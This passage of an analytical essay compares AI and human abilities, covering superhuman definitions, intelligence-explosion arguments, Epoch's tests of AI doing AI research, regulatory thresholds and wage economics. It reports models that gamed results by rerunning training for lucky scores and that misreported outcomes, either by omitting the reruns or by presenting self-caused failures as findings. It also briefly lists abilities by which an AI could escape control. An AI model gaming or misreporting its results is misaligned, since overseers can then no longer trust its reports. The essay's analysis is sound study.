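Results on individual questions are even noisier. Suppose an old and a new version each have a 90% chance of answering any question correctly, and we put 1,000 questions to each of them once. On average, the new version will get 90 questions wrong that the old one got right, and 90 right that the old one got wrong. Someone who collected only the first 90 could report them as regressions, even though the chance of a correct answer had not changed.

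Asking each question repeatedly helps separate real losses from chance. If the old version gets a question right ten times out of ten and the new one only two times out of ten, the new one has almost certainly got worse at it. If the two versions were equally good, a split of the 12 correct answers that favoured the old one this heavily would occur about once in 2,800 questions. The repeated runs in *Humanity's First Exam* would suit this kind of comparison.

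If a model's true success rate on a test falls by 14 points, it must have become worse at some of the questions, but it can also have become worse at some when the rate rises by 14 points, as long as it gained more on others. We should therefore expect a new model to dominate its predecessor much more often on short lists of broad categories, as GPT-5 dominates GPT-4, than on long lists of specific questions.

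### Which gaps are closing

AI has caught up fastest on tasks with a clear measure of success. On the standard version of ARC-AGI-3, the best score rose from under 1% to 79% in about eight months. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty. AI has also improved at work whose quality people have to judge, with scores on the *Remote Labor Index* rising from under 3% to 41% in 13 months.

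*We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October round of Epoch's tests of AI on its own work, models were still better at clearly defined tasks, such as coding and data analysis, than at tasks requiring judgement. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of runs produced no answer. It then reported these failures as an important finding about the models. Fable 5.1 was given many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, whereas a human designer made a simple one.

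Both of those models met 65% of the requirements on average. A month later Fable 5.2 reached 82%, while GPT-6.2 Astra stayed at 65%. Hong and colleagues warn that such percentages don't measure how close a job is to automation, because a model may meet the easy requirements first. Every October submission would have needed revision or been rejected if a person had handed it in.

Epoch had also removed one task, making a basic chart, because Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably on the first try. Evaluators have good reason to drop tasks that no longer distinguish between models, but doing so makes the remaining list less favourable to AI. If they drop each task once a machine can do it, people will stay ahead on every remaining task, however much AI improves. To measure how the comparison with people is changing, we have to keep the tasks that machines can already do.

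## What "superhuman" means without a single scale

When a machine overtakes people on one task after another, whether it has become superhuman depends on which people we compare it with. The table gives invented scores for four standards of comparison. In this example, three specialists each score 10 at one task and 3 at the other two.

| | Mathematics | Negotiation | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
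| Typical person | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Best all-round person | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| Human envelope | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Humanity working together with its tools | 14 | 11 | 13 |

A machine that scores 8 at every task dominates the typical person and the best all-round person, but is incomparable with each specialist. A machine that scores 11 at every task is better than every individual at everything, but humanity working together still beats it at mathematics and diagnosis and ties with it at negotiation.

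Dominance alone can't pick out the best single person, because the all-round person and the specialists are incomparable. To choose one, we have to add up their scores or use some other formula. We don't need a formula to say that a machine is at least as good as every person at every task. Such a machine must match the best mathematician at mathematics and the best negotiator at negotiation, so it has reached the human envelope. "Better than any human at everything" therefore sets the envelope as the standard, although it sounds like a claim about individuals. Kelly's denial that one entity will exceed us in everything is most plausible on this reading.

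### Which standard each definition uses

In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good described an "ultraintelligent machine" that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever" (quoted in David Chalmers, *The Singularity*, 2010). Good's machine must be far above the human envelope, because it has to beat every person at every intellectual activity by a wide margin.

*Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* (2022) defines "superhuman" in almost the same words as dominance. A machine is superhuman if it outperforms a representative human player in at least one game and that player doesn't outperform it in any. The paper also requires that experts not judge the machine's play to be worse than the average person's. In games where one player's gain isn't the other's loss, a machine could do well against a perfectly rational opponent but badly with ordinary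 people.

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest". The definition doesn't specify which humans. According to *AI as IA* (2025), Bostrom also allowed for domain-specific superintelligences, which are vastly better than people in one field and useless outside it. But as Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out, Bostrom describes AI progress on a single scale, even though he defines superintelligence task by task. On that scale, a system reaches the human level, then matches the combined intellectual ability of all humanity, and finally becomes a "strong superintelligence" far beyond it.

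*Position* (Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues, 2023) sets out Google DeepMind's levels of AGI. A "Competent" AGI performs at least as well as the median skilled adult on most non-physical tasks, and an "Expert" one reaches the 90th percentile. The next level is the 99th percentile, where about 10,000 of every million people with a skill would still be better than the machine. The top level, "Superhuman", means outperforming 100% of humans, according to a summary by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute.

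"Skilled adults" are people who have the skill in question, so the comparison group changes from task to task. A machine that matched the median Finnish translator, the median tax lawyer and the median organic chemist would be only Competent at each job, but hardly anyone could do all three. Even a Competent machine would therefore be much better than a typical person at many specialised skills.

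Two other definitions compare AI with groups of people as well as individuals. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) describes full AGI as doing everything the most capable people can do, and superintelligence as performing feats that "no human or even collection of humans can". Genewein and colleagues require artificial superintelligence to outperform large groups of experts on virtually all tasks.

| Definition | Human standard | Tasks on which the machine must exceed or match it |
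|---|---|---|
| Superhuman AGI in *Exploring the Constraints on Artificial General Intelligence* | A representative player | All games |
| Competent AGI in Morris and colleagues | The median person with each skill | Most |
| Superhuman AGI in Morris and colleagues | The human envelope | Most |
| Full AGI in *Keep the Future Human* | The human envelope | All cognitive tasks |
| Good's ultraintelligent machine | The human envelope | All intellectual activities |
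| Bostrom's superintelligence | Unspecified | Virtually all |
| ASI in Genewein and colleagues | Large groups of experts | Virtually all |

Chalmers initially uses a single measure of intelligence. His "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and his "AI++" is at least as far beyond that person as that person is beyond a mouse. He later drops the assumption that such a measure exists.

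### How much "virtually" allows

The words "most" and "virtually all" weaken dominance to near-dominance. On a list of 1,000 tasks, "most" allows up to 499 exceptions, and "virtually all" allows ten if it means 99%. A system could reach the top DeepMind level and still be worse than a typical adult at hundreds of tasks, so it might not dominate anyone.

Allowing even a few exceptions makes a standard much easier to meet. Suppose a machine has an independent 99.5% chance of beating the human envelope on each of 1,000 tasks. It has less than a 1% chance of winning on all of them, but about a 99% chance of losing on no more than ten. Bostrom's phrase "greatly exceeds" makes the standard harder to meet, because a narrow lead on a task no longer counts.

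A machine with an uneven profile may be late to meet a standard that requires the human median on nearly every task, because the date depends on some of its weakest abilities. By then it may be far ahead on the rest. Genewein and colleagues expect the first human-level AGI to already be superhuman at many tasks. If ability were a single scale, an improving machine would have to pass through the human level, but with many abilities it may never have a profile like a person's.

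Chilson and Schwitzgebel expect some exceptions to last. They adopt the philosopher Susan Schneider's idea of a "savant" AI, which is far better than people in some areas and far worse in others. They think such a system is much more likely than a general superintelligence, because people will probably keep some advantages as long as brains and AI systems have different architectures. But a machine with a much larger budget could still catch up on the tasks that suit it least.

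### People with better tools

The human standard also rises as people acquire better tools. In the extreme case described by Genewein and colleagues, people may use any technology, so they could match an ASI at every task by building one and giving it the task.

To avoid this, they compare an ASI with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single task using the technology of 2010. The ASI must reliably do better in perhaps a tenth of the time. In Ngo's notation for groups, this is roughly a (*t*, *n*)-AGI with *t* equal to ten years and *n* in the tens of thousands. A group of 20,000 would put 200,000 years of work into each task, so a machine could be well above the human envelope and still do worse than the group.

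Genewein and colleagues also considered calling a system an ASI if adding a large group of people to it made virtually no difference to its performance. This criterion requires more than dominance over people. Suppose a machine finds 95% of the errors in a contract, a person finds 80%, and their misses are independent. Together they find 99%. So a person who is worse than a machine at every task can still improve its results if the two make different mistakes.

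### Good's argument needs only one ability

Good expected an ultraintelligent machine to start an "intelligence explosion". The argument runs as follows:

1. An ultraintelligent machine is better than any person at every intellectual activity.
2. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
3. The machine can therefore design better machines than people can.
4. Those machines can design better ones in turn, and so on, leaving human intelligence far behind.

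I. J. Good assumes a machine that is better than people at every intellectual activity, but he uses this assumption only to show that the machine is better at designing machines. A machine that was better at design and worse at everything else could also start a process in which machines design better machines. That process would surpass people in other respects only if the other abilities improved too.

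A machine might also be able to design better machines than people can without being able to design one better than itself. Chalmers argues that if people designed the first such machine, it should be able to improve on itself, because it is no better than the best machine people can design and it is a better designer than they are. To continue the argument beyond that machine, we have to assume that each gain in design ability leads to another of similar size.

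*Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* objects that Bostrom's version of the argument changes the meaning of "intelligence" halfway through. At first it means superiority at every human task, which includes designing AI. But intelligence can grow in proportion to itself only if it is a single quantity, and a list of separate abilities isn't one. Each ability may need its own kind of improvement. A commenter replied that an AI could make progress on several variables at once.

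A small calculation supports the commenter's reply, provided every necessary ability keeps improving. Suppose designing AI takes coding and judgement, and each generation's score in either ability is the previous generation's score plus a tenth of its score in the other. If both start at 1, both grow by 10% per generation and reach about 117 after 50 generations. Each generation dominates the one before, so the explosion doesn't require combining the two abilities into a single measure of intelligence. But if judgement stays at 1, coding gains only 0.1 per generation and reaches just 6 after 50 generations, so one necessary ability that fails to improve can prevent an explosion.

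### Replacing intelligence with a self-amplifying ability

Chalmers restates the argument without intelligence. It uses an ability *G*, such as programming, and another ability *H* that we care about, such as some kind of reasoning. For any system *x*, *G*(*x*) is its level of *G*, and *G′*(*x*) is the highest level of *G* it can give to a system it creates. There are two premises:

1. *G* is *self-amplifying*. People can create a system with more *G* than they have, and if system *a* has more *G* than system *b*, then *G′*(*a*)/*G′*(*b*) is at least *G*(*a*)/*G*(*b*). This has to hold for people and for every system in the series that starts with them.
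2. *G* *loosely tracks* *H* in those systems. For every level of *H*, there is a level of *G* above which a system is sure to exceed it.

Chalmers concludes that both *G* and *H* will go far beyond human levels unless something stops the systems from using their abilities, such as disasters, shortages of resources, lack of motivation or deliberate prevention.

Suppose people create a machine with 1.1 times their own level of *G*. By the self-amplification premise, that machine can create one with at least 1.1 times its own level, and so on. After *n* generations the level is at least 1.1ⁿ times the human one, so a hundredfold increase takes at most 49 generations. By the tracking premise, *H* rises too, though possibly much more slowly.

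This version still needs a numerical measure of *G*, and the choice of measure matters because the premise compares ratios. Chalmers acknowledges that if the argument works for one measure of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail for a rescaled one, such as its logarithm. The same difficulty applies to *G*. A measure with natural units would make the premise easier to test. For example, we could measure design ability by how little computation a designer needs to improve a model by a given amount.

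Chalmers considers diminishing returns perhaps the most serious reason to doubt self-amplification. If a 10% gain leads to a 5% gain in the next generation, then 2.5% and so on, growth levels off about 21% above the starting level. He replies that a fairly small difference in ability seems to produce the large difference between what Alan Turing designed and what an average person designs. This is weak evidence, because several other people were developing computers at the time, and an inventor's success depends on many things besides ability.

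### Whether other abilities rise with design ability

The argument's importance depends on the correlation between *G* and *H*. An explosion in programming ability alone would matter less to most people than one that also affected science, war or medicine. Chalmers calls the strength of these correlations an open question.

People's scores on mental tests rise together, and so do current models' benchmark scores, but we can't infer from this whether abilities would keep rising together in a series of machines that each aimed to make the next a better designer. In Epoch's "contingent" world, where abilities rise together because developers work on all of them, the correlation could disappear once machines chose what to work on.

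The premise can be weakened, however. Chalmers notes that it needs to hold only for some type of system that can keep creating others of its type. Design ability also needs to correlate only with the ability to *create* systems that have *H*, not with having *H*. Programmers who play chess badly, for example, have already written programs that beat world champions. A series of machine designers could likewise remain poor at diplomacy and still create an excellent diplomat.

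This works best where a designer can tell whether a new system is better than the old one, as in chess. It is harder for tasks that depend on judgement, where designers may not agree on what counts as an improvement. Some abilities also need information that design skill can't supply. To predict whether a drug will cause harm after ten years of use, a machine may need records of patients who have taken it for ten years. Until those records exist, even a very high level of *G* may not guarantee a high level of *H*. An explosion in design ability would therefore probably raise some abilities much more than others.

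### A test of inventing training methods

Inventing better ways to train AI is close to the ability in Good's argument. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an early test of this by Epoch AI, which gave Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol 3,000 processor-hours each to invent a new technique for post-training, which refines a model after its main training. The goal was to match Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recently published technique in which a model teaches itself using its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper or had access to the internet.

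On a generous assessment, GPT-5.6 Sol's technique achieved 35% of SDPO's gain over a strong existing method, but it made training much slower. Epoch put the share at 15% when it compared the techniques after similar training times and counted only gains within the scope of the task. Sol seems to have achieved even this by copying earlier methods. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement.

Both models also repeated nearly identical training runs to get a better score by chance. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints", but its write-up mentioned them only in passing, and Sol's didn't mention them at all. This matters for self-improvement because a designer has to know whether a new design is really better. A series of machines that mistook luck for progress could report steady gains without improving.

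The models also had difficulty carrying out ideas. GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which came out while Epoch was completing the study, had probably learned about SDPO in training. Astra got the highest score by rebuilding part of SDPO, while Fable 5.1 tried to implement it and gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original paper, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the paper's text.

The test is demanding because its standard is one published success, and many research projects never produce anything as good. Epoch also didn't give a human team the same task and 3,000 hours. The models fell short of something close to the human envelope for this kind of research, but that doesn't show they would lose to a typical researcher. Both companies have since released newer models, and Owen and Bye describe progress as exceptionally fast.

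Other evidence also shows models doing better with known methods than with new ones. Prime Intellect, an AI company, had models work without internet access on a version of the NanoGPT speedrun that counts training steps, where the baseline was 3,290 steps and the human record was 2,600. Fable 5 and Opus 5 did much better than the other models, but no run produced a fundamentally new method. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol did the post-training from a fairly vague prompt. This is a substantial piece of AI development, but it falls short of self-amplification, which requires a system to create one better than itself.

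According to the same article, Anthropic said in June 2026 that no AI had yet achieved full recursive self-improvement, in which a system designs its successor without human help. Anthropic added that Claude could handle the incremental work between major changes of approach, and that people made only a single-digit percentage of the decisions about direction. People could contribute more than that percentage suggests if their few decisions include the ones that change the approach. Together, the results suggest that the models Epoch tested did not satisfy the self-amplification premise, but they don't show how far the models were from satisfying it.

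### Power and danger without dominance

A machine could be dangerous long before it was better than people at everything. *Human ≠ AGI* (2020) argues that it would only need to outperform them in a few strategic domains. Bostrom named six "cognitive superpowers" that could let an AI escape control: amplifying its own intelligence, strategising, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. *Critique of Superintelligence Part 1* argues that a machine skilled only at prediction and planning probably wouldn't acquire all six.

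An AI might not need all six abilities, so lacking one protects people only if the AI can't acquire it or do without it. An AI that can earn money can pay people to do what it does badly, and one that is good at hacking may be able to steal money or computing power.

It also matters how an attacker compares with the defender, including the defender's AI systems. Even a defender with the better system can lose if an attacker needs to succeed only once. Suppose a program has 100 security flaws and the defender's AI has a 99% chance of finding each one. It has a 63% chance of missing at least one, and a less capable attacker may happen to find what it missed.

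Some dangers don't require superhuman ability. A system with only an ordinary specialist's knowledge of making pathogens could be dangerous if it shared that knowledge with thousands of people who lacked it. Morris and colleagues warn that the order in which a system gains abilities may also matter for safety, for example if it learns a lot about chemical engineering before it can reason well about ethics. So two systems with the same average score can pose very different risks.

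### One threshold or several

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, uses one number, the amount of computation used in training, as its main test for the most powerful general-purpose models. If training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, the Act presumes that the model poses systemic risk and imposes extra duties on its developer. The developer can contest the presumption, and the European Commission can also designate models on other grounds, such as their test results or number of users.

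The threshold is set on a model's training computation, which only indirectly indicates what the model can do. A developer can calculate this budget before training begins, while tests of ability come later and may miss something. But the link between budget and ability changes. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computation needed for a given level of performance falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model as capable as one that took 10²⁵ operations in 2024 would take about 4 × 10²³ in 2027, far below the threshold.

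Companies' frameworks often set a separate threshold for each ability. In its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), OpenAI treats all three models in the family, including the small and cheap Luna, as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk. None reached the High threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it adapted its safeguards to each model's profile.

If each ability has its own threshold, a model that dominates another on those abilities crosses every threshold that the weaker one crosses. A threshold on training computation doesn't guarantee this, because it can cover an inefficient model and exempt a better one that took less computation to train. A threshold on average ability avoids this problem, but it could miss a specialist. A model that scored 95 in cybersecurity and 20 in each of four other fields would average only 35.

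But ability thresholds can miss dangerous combinations. Suppose an attack requires two steps that succeed or fail independently, and a rule applies to any model with at least an 80% chance of success at either. A model with a 75% chance at each step falls below the threshold but completes the attack 56% of the time. One with chances of 80% and 10% triggers the rule but completes the attack only 8% of the time. Evaluators who anticipate the attack can fix this by testing it as a single task.

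The two approaches also differ in who controls them. A company can revise its own framework and usually runs many of the tests itself, whereas the Act applies to every developer in the European market. A regulator could combine the approaches by using computation to decide which models to test and measured abilities to decide which safeguards those models need.

### What the dominated party can still offer

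People could still have useful work if an AI dominated them, even if they never caught its mistakes, because the AI's time is limited. Suppose the AI and a person can each spend an hour either designing products or writing letters.

| | Designs per hour | Letters per hour | Letters given up for each design |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 100 | 1,000 | 10 |
| Person | 1 | 50 | 50 |

The AI is better at both tasks, but the person has a *comparative advantage* in letters, because the person gives up less design work for each letter. An hour of the person's letter-writing saves the AI three minutes, in which it can make five designs. The person could make only one design in that hour, so the person should write letters.

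Comparative advantage determines which work the person should do, but it doesn't guarantee a good wage. If an hour of the AI's time costs $2, the AI can produce 50 letters for 10 cents or one design for 2 cents. The person's hour is therefore worth at most 10 cents to an employer who can buy as much AI time as they like. At these speeds, the limit is 5% of the price of an AI-hour, so the person could earn $15 an hour only if an AI-hour cost at least $300.

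### Whether computation stays scarce

Whether demand for human labour can survive an abundant supply of AGI "workers" is a crucial question, according to a document on METR's website. The economics writer Noah Smith argued in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI* (2024) that it can. Computing power is limited, so using AI for one job means not using it for another. If the most valuable uses take all the available computing power, people can have well-paid work even in jobs that AI would do better.

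In the example, this would require designs to stay valuable. If AI time is fully booked and each design sells for $3, an AI-hour is worth $300, and an hour the person spends on letters is worth $15, the price of the five designs it makes possible. But a company that can supply AI time for $2 an hour and sell it for $300 has a strong incentive to build more computers. As it does, the extra designs lower the price of design, and the person's wage falls too. The wage stays up only if something such as a shortage of chips or electricity limits construction, or if demand for what AI produces grows as fast as the supply.

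Matthew Barnett, in *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (2025), argued that comparative advantage doesn't guarantee wages above subsistence. People and AI can both gain from trade at a wage too low to live on. Barnett worried that the number of AI workers could grow much faster than the physical capital they need, such as factories and equipment, so that an additional worker, human or AI, would add very little output.

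In *We Won't Be Missed* (2025), the economist Pascual Restrepo models an economy in which computation can do all economically valuable work. As computation grows, wages approach the value of the computation needed to replace a worker, and labour's share of income approaches zero. Wages need not be low, because labour's share can shrink as the rest of the economy grows. If replacing an hour of someone's work took ten AI-hours at $2 each, that person could earn up to $20 an hour. The letter-writer earns little because the AI needs only three minutes to do the same work.

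Smith's and Barnett's conclusions therefore depend largely on how much it will cost to replace human work with computation. Recent trends favour Barnett. Genewein and colleagues estimate that the computing cost of a fixed AI workload falls at least fourfold a year. At that rate, the $2 AI-hour would cost about 3 cents after three years, and the letter-writer's hour would be worth less than a fifth of a cent. Stewart (2026), in the October 8 issue of *The Epoch Brief*, reports Epoch AI's estimate that up to nearly two billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. If they worked around the clock, they would put in as many hours as about eight billion people working 40 hours a week.

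There are also reasons to expect computation to stay scarce. Genewein and colleagues note that more advanced AI might need much more of it, that companies may use new capacity for research, and that attackers and defenders in computer security may each keep buying more to stay ahead of the other. They also think many cognitive tasks may still require people, which would make people a bottleneck. In that case the AI wouldn't dominate people, and human work could become more valuable as the other inputs to production became cheaper.

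Customers' preferences could have a similar effect. If someone wants a human teacher, nurse or singer, an AI can't meet that preference however well it performs, so people would stay ahead in at least one task. How many people could live on such work would depend on how many customers cared and how much they could afford to pay.
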